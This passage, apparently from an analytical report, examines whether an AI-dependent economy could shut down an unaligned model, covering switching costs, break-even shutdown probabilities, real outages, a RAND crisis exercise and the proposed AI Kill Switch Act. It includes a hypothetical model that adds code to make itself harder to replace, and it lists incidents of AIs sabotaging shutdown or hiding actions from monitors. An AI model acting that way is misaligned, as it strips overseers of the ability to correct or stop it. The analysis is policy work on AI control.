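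The test could be applied to a single function by comparing how long the function can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable with how long the fallback takes to reach an acceptable level of service. If the fallback takes longer, the function depends on the AI. For example, if shops can go without deliveries of fresh food for three days and the haulage firm needs two months to rehire dispatchers and repair its records, food distribution depends on the AI. Airbnb probably doesn't depend on AI for its summaries, despite their number, because it could go without them while it found another way to produce them.

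The firm could end its dependence without using the AI any less. It could keep enough practised dispatchers to take over within a day, or its customers could hold more stock. A firm that uses AI for 90% of its planning may be safer than one that uses it for 30%, if the first has a working fallback and the second has none for that 30%. Surveys of how many firms use AI don't measure this difference.

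### What the House found about Chinese models

The clearest recent evidence on whether dependence on AI can be reversed comes from American companies that use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report in November, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Their Republican chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of network equipment. Another House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

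According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the warning was that Chinese models, once established, would take several years to remove and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen's foreword is less definite. It applies "years" and "billions" to foreign technology in general that has spread through networks and public services, with Huawei, ZTE and the drone maker DJI as examples. The chairmen write that AI models are far harder to trace than equipment is to locate, and that replacing them "can take months of work". They expect the problem to grow, and warn against waiting five years to discover that much of the United States runs on Chinese AI and needs another expensive removal programme.

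DoorDash told the investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had cost at least $5,000 each to run. It estimated that one model, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months to replace, but that it could move most of its other uses to something else almost immediately.

Most of what DoorDash described is therefore use without dependence. The $5,000 is a small sum for a company of that size and may cover little more than a trial, although the figure of 25 sounds like heavy reliance. The six-month estimate fits the haulage example, in which an AI becomes hard to remove once other systems are built around it. But DoorDash was under congressional investigation for using Chinese models, so it had good reason to say that it could give them up easily. Its estimate is also for one company changing models when it chooses,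 with its engineers free to work on the change. If thousands of companies had to replace the same model in the same week, they would compete for the same engineers and chips.

National figures are even harder to interpret. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises part of the committees' report. But an engineer may download a model, test it and delete it, while one download can supply a product with millions of users. Spending is also a poor guide, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. These figures can show that companies are interested in the models, but not how many would be in trouble without them.

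A company that has downloaded an open-weight model depends less on the developer than a customer who rents a service does, because it can keep running the model on its own servers even if the developer withdraws it or changes the terms for later versions. This also makes a dangerous model harder to stop.

### Whether firms could switch to another model

DoorDash's answers support the main objection to the second premise. Using an AI is different from depending on it, and an economy can depend on AI in general without depending on any particular model. If one model turns out to be unaligned, its customers can buy from another company. Customers already switch models for much less serious reasons. DoorDash, for example, changed the models behind its code reviewer to get better results for less money.

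The objection is strongest when only one model is faulty. The haulage firm could send its orders to a rival's AI, check the new plans against the old ones for a few days and then stop the faulty model. Existing contracts with two suppliers would make this quicker, but only if each supplier's model can do the whole job. DoorDash's code reviewer, for example, uses two models for different work. Fable 5 could presumably take over the easier reviews from Kimi K2.6 at a higher price, but Kimi K2.6 might do the harder ones badly.

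The firm also has to know that the new model is really different from the old one. Anysphere sold its flagship Composer 2 model under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI only after an independent developer identified it. A software company that gave up Moonshot's Kimi models because of a fault in how Moonshot trains them could have switched to Composer 2 and kept the fault. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help buyers avoid this mistake.

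Models can share a fault even if neither is built on the other. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a common weakness, which makes several services fail under similar conditions, from a failure that spreads because one service needs another. Either could prevent a successful switch to another service, but a common weakness is the more serious problem if the AI is unaligned. Besides using similar data and methods, some developers train their models on the outputs of other companies' models. The House committees cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs from American systems. A model's tendency to keep itself in use might pass to another company's model through such training.

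Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a fallback is useful only if it is independent of the fault that makes it necessary. A haulage firm worried about an outage in one data centre can fall back on a second copy of the same model in another city. But if the firm is worried about the model's goals, the second copy is just as dangerous because it has the same goals. A rival's model is a better fallback in that case, provided it doesn't have the same fault.

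The other suppliers also need enough chips. Suppose OpenAI, which has 11% of the world's AI computing power, stopped all its models. Suppose also that the other companies' models needed as much computing as OpenAI's for the same work, and that each company had been using one-fifth of its chips to serve customers, in line with Li and Bye's guess. The others could absorb all of OpenAI's customers by raising that share to about 22.5%, perhaps by pausing some training. If each company had already been using nine-tenths of its chips to serve customers, the others would fall slightly short even if they used all their chips.

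If OpenAI's models were shut down, its idle chips could run other companies' models. But those companies would have to put their model weights, their most valuable files, on a competitor's machines, or the data centres' owners would have to rent the space to somebody new. Neither is likely to happen in a few hours. The switch would be hardest at peak times, when chips are already short. Somebody would also have to decide which customers went without, and a supplier with too few chips might well serve those who paid most before those that distributed food.

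An unaligned model could slow all of this down. The model in the invented case has been adding code that makes it harder to replace, so an estimate like DoorDash's six months would be too short, because it assumes that nobody is obstructing the work. If the firm's programmers rely on the same model to write the changeover software, they will have to find another model first.

Switching suppliers doesn't help when every available model may have the fault. The firm then has to fall back on people and older software, and what it can do depends on decisions it made years earlier to save money. Its five remaining dispatchers once planned a quarter of its routes, so without the old software they could keep at most about 75 of the 300 lorries moving, and fewer if they have lost as much skill as the doctors in Poland seem to have.

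## What a shutdown would cost and when it would be worth the price

A haulage firm that can run only 75 of its 300 lorries will have a bad month. The argument's third premise is that, across a whole economy, stopping the AI would cost too much. Whether the cost is too high depends on how much harm the shutdown prevents. Spending $1 trillion to stop an AI would be well worth it if that averted a catastrophe but not if the AI was harmless, and the people deciding won't know which is the case.

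### The break-even probability

Suppose that stopping an AI costs C, that the disaster it might cause would cost L, and that a stop has a probability e of preventing the disaster. If p is the chance of disaster when people leave the AI running, a stop saves p × e × L on average. It pays when this is more than C, which means when

p > C / (e × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of disaster above which stopping the AI is worth its cost to the person deciding.

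Suppose an economy produces $85 billion a day, roughly as much as the United States, and the disaster would cost $10 trillion. A 30-day shutdown would certainly prevent it, because engineers could replace the AI in that time. If AI supports 5% of output and half of that has no fallback, the shutdown costs 2.5% of output for 30 days, or about $64 billion. The break-even probability, meaning the chance of disaster above which the shutdown is worth its cost, is then about 0.6%. If AI supports 50% of output and 80% of that has no fallback, the shutdown costs about $1 trillion and the break-even probability is about 10%.

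These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. A $10 trillion disaster would cost somewhat less than the COVID-19 pandemic. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) puts the pandemic's cost at $14.4 trillion, the average of two earlier estimates.

A low break-even probability means accepting many false alarms. If the chance of disaster were just above 0.6% each time, a government following the rule would order about 157 stops for every disaster it prevented, and 156 of them would be unnecessary in hindsight. At 10%, nine in ten would be unnecessary. Few ministers would keep their jobs after ordering three unnecessary stops. The rule therefore produces the most false alarms while stopping is still cheap, and people may begin to ignore warnings before the expensive decisions arrive.

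The rule also depends on how well the stop works. If half the danger comes from copies on machines nobody can reach, e falls to 0.5 and both break-even probabilities double.

Officials can also choose a measure short of a full shutdown. Suppose that removing the AI's permission to change software costs $10 billion and has a 70% chance of preventing the disaster. This measure is worth its cost once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.14%. A full shutdown costs $54 billion more and raises the chance of prevention by 30 percentage points, so it is the better choice only when the chance of disaster exceeds 1.8%. Between 0.14% and 1.8%, officials should contain the AI and leave it running, even though a full shutdown would also be better than doing nothing above 0.6%.

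### Costs that fall on different people

A company can apply the same rule and reach a different answer, because it counts only its own losses. Suppose the developer is worth $500 billion and would bear the whole $64 billion cost of a stop. Its shareholders can't lose more than the $500 billion, so they would bear at most 5% of a $10 trillion disaster. The company's break-even probability is then about 13%, twenty times society's. In the more dependent economy, the stop would cost $1 trillion, more than the company is worth, so on financial grounds alone it would keep the AI running even if disaster were certain.

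No real developer would bear all of C, since much of it would fall on customers such as the haulage firm. If the developer paid only 5% of C, its break-even probability would happen to match society's. The disaster would also harm the developer's directors personally. A decision-maker's break-even probability is too high when they bear a larger share of the cost of stopping than of the disaster.

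If the disaster is human extinction, L becomes enormous and the break-even probability falls towards zero. L must still be finite if extinction is to be compared with anything else. If the loss were infinite, as some people would call it, any chance of extinction above zero would justify any cost, and under the rule we would have to shut down every AI today, along with many biology laboratories.

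Stix and colleagues put the cost of human extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and a $600 trillion estimate by the legal scholar Richard Posner, who valued a life at $50,000. At that figure, the $1 trillion stop is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above about 0.2%, and the $64 billion stop is worth its cost above about 0.01%. Both thresholds are probably too high, because US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules, 200 times Posner's figure.

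In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a planner who chooses between two futures on humanity's behalf, an approach that avoids putting a price on extinction. In one future, people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, an AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work takes over, and growth rises to 30% a year unless the AI turns out to be misaligned, in which case everyone dies at once. The planner discounts the future by 3% a year and values extra consumption less the richer people already are. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred version, the planner accepts the AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

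That result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The planner accepts a 45% chance of extinction if it loses value somewhat more slowly, so that welfare can grow without limit, but only about 0.001% if it loses value faster. The planner also accepts less risk when growth is slower. In the preferred version, the tolerable risk is only 0.11% if the AI raises growth to 5%, which is perhaps nearer to what a human-level AI would do.

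Growiec and Prettner's planner gives up the AI's benefits forever, whereas a stop might last only a month, which suggests that an even smaller risk would justify a stop. But the planner's alternative is an economy that never came to depend on the AI. People who stop an AI after years of dependence would be worse off than that for a while, and how much worse depends on what relied on the AI's work.

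### Why an essential input costs more than its share

The worked example assumes that losing the AI behind 2.5% of output reduces output by 2.5%. Hulten's theorem, from 1978, is a well-known justification for this kind of estimate. Under the theorem, when one industry's productivity changes slightly in a competitive and efficient economy, total output changes by the industry's sales as a share of GDP multiplied by the change in its productivity. If an industry's sales equal 3% of GDP and its productivity falls by 1%, output falls by about 0.03%, however complicated the supply chains are.

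David Baqaee, writing in the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021), points out that US electricity production and the retailer Walmart both have sales of roughly 3% of GDP. Under Hulten's theorem, a small disruption to either would therefore have the same effect. This is wrong for large disruptions. If every Walmart closed, people would shop elsewhere, but a factory without electricity can't buy something else to run its machines.

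*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to large disruptions by accounting for how an industry's share of sales changes as its product becomes scarce. When electricity runs short, buyers bid up its price and its share rises sharply, so each further loss does more damage than the one before. Walmart's share shrinks when its business is disrupted, so further losses matter less. Baqaee reports that accounting for these changes almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on output.

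A standard formula shows how large the difference can get. Suppose an input accounts for 3% of spending and a fraction a of it remains after a disruption. Output, as a fraction of its old level, is

[0.97 + 0.03 × a^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily users can replace the input with other things. The table compares an input that is easy to replace (σ = 5) with one that is very hard to replace (σ = 0.2).

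| Share of the input lost | Fall in output, using only its 3% share | Easy to replace | Hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 53% |

When only a tenth of the input is lost, the three columns are nearly equal, so we can learn little from small interruptions about the effects of a large one. A company might stop its AI for an hour every month, lose almost nothing, and wrongly conclude that it could do without the AI for a month.

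Whether losing an AI would be more like losing Walmart or losing electricity depends on what fallbacks remain, which can't be measured by how much is spent on the AI. Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models without paying the models' developers, so judged by spending, those models would look almost worthless to the US economy.

The daily cost of a shutdown would also change over time. Baqaee notes that the damage depends on how quickly workers and equipment can move to where they are needed, so the daily cost would fall as retired dispatchers returned to work. But he also describes how one firm's failure can bring down its suppliers and customers. That would raise the cost, and the firms that closed wouldn't reopen when the AI came back. A 30-day shutdown could therefore cost well over or well under 30 times as much as a one-day shutdown.

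If the first worked example understated the damage as badly as the simple estimates for the oil shocks did, the stop would cost about $190 billion and the break-even probability would be 1.9%. Output lost during a 30-day stop could not exceed $2.55 trillion, the cost of halting all production in the United States, and at that cost the break-even probability would be 26%. This limit leaves out deaths and any losses that continue after production restarts, which could easily exceed the lost output in a stop that severe.

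### What real outages have cost

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled flights and some businesses closed for days. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, or about 6% of one day's US output.

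Parametrix monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, so it has good data and a reason to draw attention to such losses. Its fuller analysis, *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), combined monitoring data with the company's own model of financial losses and found that the failure disrupted 124 of the 499 companies. It did not count the knock-on losses of smaller businesses that rely on those companies, so the true cost was higher.

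The losses were uneven. Parametrix estimated that health care lost $1.94 billion and banking $1.15 billion (Claims Journal, 2024). The two industries bore 57% of the total loss but earn only 20% of the 500 companies' revenue. The average loss per company ranged from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. If stopping an AI caused similarly uneven losses, good fallbacks in a few industries would remove much of the cost.

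Even after the event, estimates of what insurers would pay ranged from $300 million to $1.5 billion. According to Fortune (2024), the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter expected between $300 million and $1 billion, while the risk modeller CyberCube expected $400 million to $1.5 billion. Since the lowest and highest figures differ fivefold for a failure that had already happened, a precise figure for the cost of shutting down an AI that doesn't exist yet deserves little trust. Under any of these estimates, insurers would cover only a small part of the loss, leaving most of it with the companies whose computers had crashed.

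Amazon's cloud outage of 20 October 2025 shows how a small fault can spread through hidden dependencies. An error in an automated system left a database service in northern Virginia without a working network address, so other software couldn't find it. Many of Amazon's other services relied on that database, and banks, messaging apps and government websites relied on those services. The disruption lasted about 15 hours and also affected customers in other regions, because some of Amazon's worldwide functions ran from Virginia.

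Outages of AI services are the closest thing to a trial shutdown. On 10 June 2025, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was down for many people for more than ten hours after a routine update disconnected a large number of chips from the network. For most, this was a nuisance, because they could wait or use a rival's chatbot. But companies have handed far more work to AI since then, so the same outage would probably cost more. Ten hours is also too short for shops to run out of food or firms to miss payroll.

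In failures like these, customers mostly wait while the supplier's engineers restore the service. After a deliberate shutdown the service wouldn't come back, so customers would have to find something else, and the cost would depend on how long that took. But a government could plan a shutdown, unlike an accident. It could stop the AI at a weekend, start with the least essential uses, and give hospitals a few days' notice if the danger allowed it.

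### Estimates for larger failures

Nobody has observed an economy losing an AI it depends on, so the larger cost estimates come from scenarios. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios of lost control that were specific enough to price. In one, AIs that manage electricity cause longer and longer blackouts. They assume that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months, and multiply the missing electricity by $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour, an estimate of what customers lose in an outage of 8 to 16 hours. This gives a cost of $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion, with a midpoint of $2.26 trillion.

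These costs come from what the AI does, so they belong in L and don't directly measure C, the cost of stopping it. But the same method could be used to estimate C, and it illustrates Baqaee and Farhi's point in practice. American customers pay about $130 for a megawatt-hour of electricity, and going without it costs them roughly 75 to 115 times that price. If an AI had become as hard to replace as electricity, its customers' bills would understate the cost of a shutdown to a similar degree. That multiple may be too high for a three-month shortage, since people would buy generators and move work to hours when the power was on.

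Another of the 12 scenarios does involve a shutdown. In a 2023 paper, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagined a "production web" of companies that operate without people and gradually stop serving human needs. In their best case, people manage to stop it and then face decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. Stix and colleagues put the cost at $16.7 trillion, by applying the 15% fall in world output between 1929 and 1932 to one year of today's output. They call this extremely conservative, and it is, because the loss would be ten times as large if output stayed 15% lower for ten years. The Great Depression is also a poor comparison because its factories still worked and its workers still knew their jobs, whereas people would have to relearn how to make things after the production web stopped.

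Growiec and Prettner describe a more extreme case but don't estimate its cost. An AI far more capable than people runs a fully automated world and then stops working, perhaps because it has altered itself. By then nobody understands the technology, and the AI has replaced ordinary machines with factories that only it can operate. People have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps from a primitive level and amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner say that whether this threatens human survival depends on the state of the world when the AI stops.

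In such a world C might be nearly as large as L, and even near-certain disaster might not justify a shutdown. The third premise would then be true in its strongest form. Reaching that point would take much more than a human-level AI doing most office work. People would have to spend years letting an AI replace most of the world's physical equipment with things they couldn't run.

### What the arithmetic shows

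Short of that extreme, the break-even probabilities are lower than the size of the costs might suggest.

| Cost of the stop | Break-even probability if the disaster costs $10 trillion | Break-even probability for extinction, at $543.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $64 billion | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 0.2% |
| $2.55 trillion (all US output for 30 days) | 26% | 0.5% |
| $16.7 trillion (the production web) | Never worth it | 3% |

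The table assumes that a shutdown is certain to work. Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of several leading AI companies have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 10% to 25%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, puts it below 0.01%. These guesses concern AI in general over decades, so they aren't enough to decide what to do about a particular model. But anyone who put the risk of extinction from a particular model at 10%, and thought a shutdown would work, should favour one even if it caused another Great Depression. Someone who put that risk as low as LeCun's estimate should refuse to pay even $64 billion to shut the model down.

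A costly shutdown can therefore still be rational when the danger is great enough. The fourth premise follows from the third only with a further assumption, such as that the people in charge doubt the danger, or that they would bear a larger share of the losses from a shutdown than of those from the disaster. Growiec and Prettner also suspect that the decision to deploy such an AI will rest with a few political leaders and chief executives whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for this kind of risk.

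Doubt is the easier condition to meet. The auditor in the invented case found code that made the model harder to replace, which might be a sign of a dangerous goal or merely of clumsy programming. The natural response is to investigate before stopping anything, and sometimes that is right. Suppose officials put the chance that the model will cause a $10 trillion disaster at 5%, and a month of tests would settle the question. Stopping now costs $64 billion. Waiting costs nothing if the model is harmless, but if it is dangerous there is some chance, m, that the month's delay makes it too late to prevent the disaster. The expected cost of waiting is

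5% × [m × $10 trillion + (1 − m) × $64 billion]

This is less than $64 billion when m is below about 12%. If the tests might be wrong, waiting is worth less, so the limit is lower.

The limit also falls if the cost of stopping rises in the meantime. If that cost rose to $1 trillion by the time the results came in, waiting would make sense only if m were below about 3%. Costs wouldn't rise that much in a month, but they might over several years of growing dependence. Repeated short delays can also add up to more risk than the limit allows. Suppose each month's delay carries a 5% chance of being too late, well under the 12% limit, but the tests keep proving inconclusive and officials keep asking for another month. After a year, the chance that they have waited too long is 46%.

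Waiting can make a shutdown more or less disruptive, depending on what people do in the meantime. If the haulage firm spends the month rehiring dispatchers and repairing its records, stopping the AI later will cause less disruption than stopping it today. But a shutdown will be more disruptive by the time the officials get their answer if the firm hands more routes to the AI, or if the model keeps adding code that makes it harder to replace.

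## Who could order a shutdown and whether they would

After a month of tests, the officials still have to act on the results. The argument's fourth premise is that people with the power to stop the AI will delay or refuse, even when stopping it would do society more good than harm. In the invented case, five parties could stop at least some of the copies, and each would lose something different by doing so.

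| Who | What they can stop | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Copies on servers it controls | Revenue, customers and its lead over rivals |
| A customer, such as the haulage firm | Its own use of the AI | The service, and contracts it can no longer fulfil |
| A cloud company | Copies on the machines it rents out | Rent, and perhaps a lawsuit from the developer |
| A court | Whatever a claimant has grounds to ask for | Little, but it can act only when somebody brings a case |
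| A government | Whatever the law lets it reach | Votes, tax revenue, its own use of the AI and ground to rival states |

A developer may have no control over a model after handing it to a customer. In 2026, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its Claude model during a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites unrebutted evidence that Anthropic couldn't do this. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see what users ask it, and can't "access, alter, or shut down" the model. This protects the military from interference by its supplier, but if Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in the model, it could only warn the Pentagon and rely on it to act.

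A customer can stop using the AI without anyone's permission, but that shuts down only its own copies. If a haulage firm gives up the AI and its competitors don't, it loses business and the danger is almost as great as before. A cloud company could stop far more copies, but it would be cutting off a large customer of its own, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own stakes in AI developers that rent their machines.

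A company that objects to a shutdown may find a court willing to undo it, and courts can move quickly by their own standards. Anthropic sued the Pentagon on 9 March 2026 and 17 days later won a preliminary injunction that suspended a government order to stop using Claude.

### Reasons to delay

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method that engineers use in safety-critical industries. The method treats a system as a controller that sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it, then looks for ways each part could fail. One failure they list is a human controller who recognises that an AI should be taken offline but is unwilling to do it, for any of four kinds of reason.

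- Money: the organisation relies on the AI for revenue or for an advantage over its competitors.
- Operations: critical infrastructure or services depend on the AI, and stopping it would disrupt them badly.
- Politics: powerful people have invested heavily in AI and resist anything that would limit their returns.
- Psychology: decision-makers have staked resources and their reputations on the AI, which makes it hard for them to admit that it has a problem.

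Barrett and colleagues offer the list to help engineers look for hazards, and don't estimate how common each reason is. All four reasons could apply to one person. Suppose the haulage firm's operations director chose the AI, dismissed 15 dispatchers because of it and earned a bonus for the savings. When the auditor reports strange code, the director has a strong incentive to call it clumsy programming.

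A minister who hesitates because a shutdown would stop food deliveries is weighing a real harm, but the director's embarrassment at having bought the AI has no bearing on how dangerous it is. Better fallbacks would do little to reduce that embarrassment, so the firm would have to give the shutdown decision to someone who had no part in buying the AI.

Unclear evidence gives all of these people an excuse to wait. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to decide when to use a kill switch, possibly before they had all the information. A period without accidents can also make them less willing to order a shutdown. Barrett and colleagues warn that organisations may then relax safeguards because they mistake luck for proof that the safeguards were unnecessary. A government that had already ordered several needless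 shutdowns would be especially prone to this mistake.

Decision-makers may also hold back from a shutdown because they expect their rivals to carry on. Suppose four companies run models with the same fault, and any one model could cause the disaster. A company that stops alone loses its customers to the other three without preventing the disaster. No probability of disaster is then high enough to justify stopping alone, although a joint stop by all four might be well worthwhile. Governments face the same problem with other countries.

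Vermeer, the RAND scientist, was probably right that incentives work against using a kill switch, at least for a single company. But if only that company's model is faulty, rivals can take over much of its work during a shutdown. This makes the shutdown very costly for the company's shareholders but less disruptive for everyone else, so a government should be more willing than the company to order one.

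### What officials did in a mock crisis

Vermeer also co-authored *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on how US officials might respond to an AI that nobody controls. It describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each run, a different group played a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

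The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, a week later, participants learned that AI agents with unknown goals had carried out the attack on their own, had spread through digital systems worldwide, and were taking control of factories.

All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the attack might have compromised and to disconnect critical infrastructure. They preferred to target only the riskiest systems, but they didn't know which systems were riskiest. They also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. It would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants suggested building physical off-switches into the machines, and two groups discussed what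 such switches would mean for security and civil rights.

The participants expected emergency measures to have serious social and economic side effects, but they didn't know how large those would be and asked for more analysis. Without an estimate of these effects, nobody can work out whether a shutdown is worthwhile. The participants also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care.

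Participants delayed some decisions because they didn't know who was responsible for the attack. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and prepared for a confrontation over Taiwan, but they would have needed China's help to contain an AI that had acted alone. They could hardly do both, so they looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. But when they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive preventive action, even if it was disruptive.

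The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack in a crisis than of whether they would be willing to act. Its scenario was an obvious emergency with 26 deaths, whereas the fourth premise concerns an AI that still seems to be doing its job. The participants also didn't risk losing an election or a company by ordering a shutdown. If they didn't know what to switch off even then, a real committee would probably take longer to decide.

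### An order that worked within hours

On 12 June 2026, the US government used an export-control law to force Anthropic, a leading developer, to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m., the company received a directive to suspend all access to them by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. By 10:29 that evening, ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) was reporting that they were down.

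By Anthropic's account, the evidence was thin. The company understood that somebody had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, but said the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It obeyed the order, but objected that withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds would, if applied to everyone, essentially halt the release of new models. Access returned by 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted controls that it had never explained, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

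This is strong evidence against the idea that governments will always hesitate or that companies will resist. If Anthropic was right about the flaws, the officials stopped the model too readily. But they stopped it at an easy time. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely only that week, so most customers could go back to whatever they had used a few days earlier, and Anthropic's other models kept running. The same order would have been much harder to give three years later, if hauliers had by then dismissed their dispatchers and built their business around Fable 5.

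### The AI Kill Switch Act and its rivals

Lieu and Moran cited the June order and the break-in at Hugging Face when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complain that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" because nothing more suitable existed.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an advanced AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. The companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and annually update the definitions of who and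 what they cover.

Four kinds of event would count as an incident if they happened outside testing:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The AI hides a capability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
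- The AI pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The last item could cover the hypothetical case if the Secretary concluded that the unrequested code served a goal of the model's own. The government could then act before anyone died. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

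When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider graduated steps a company might take, such as slowing the AI down, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending it or shutting it down. The company might also move work that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version, though an earlier version might have the same fault. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But the bill wouldn't oblige the Secretary to require any of the steps, and it wouldn't oblige the haulage firm to keep its dispatchers.

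After an incident, the Secretary could order any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the AI's weights and records of what it had done, and warn users where it could. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

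A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. Anthropic spent about $109 million a day on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so even the larger fine might not deter it. Refusing for 30 days would cost up to $600 million, less than 1% of the $64 billion cost of a 30-day shutdown in the earlier example. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry the directors more than the fine.

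The bill would not cover a company with a powerful new model but little revenue last year. It apparently would also not cover a developer that used a model only internally, because it applies to companies that make their AI available to others. Companies would have to maintain an off-switch, but the bill would never require the Secretary to use it. The Secretary would have more reason than a company's directors to consider losses to society, but would also take the blame if a shutdown left shelves empty.

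A poll cited by Lieu's office found that 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Voters might become less supportive if a shutdown took away something they used every day. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, a group that backs the bill, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will be able to "deploy into higher-stakes markets". He may well be right, but if hospitals and banks adopt an AI because it has an off-switch, shutting it down would be more disruptive.

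The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer, described three larger proposals, none of which is law: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, when nobody yet depends on it. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties. Developers would then bear more of the cost of a disaster, which would give them more reason to stop a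 faulty model early.

The British government has decided against a kill switch. Members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, Kelly reported on 7 September (*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). Four days later, the Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable. He thought one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and infrastructure owners (Monitor, *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*).

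Kokotajlo's point is persuasive if the aim is to stop an AI everywhere, since Britain can't switch off servers in Virginia. But a British power to disconnect one faulty model from the country's payment and delivery systems could protect them even while the model kept running abroad, provided that the banks and hauliers had something else to use.

### OpenAI's reversal over GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested, including some who regarded GPT-4o as a friend or confidant. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and the company did so within days.

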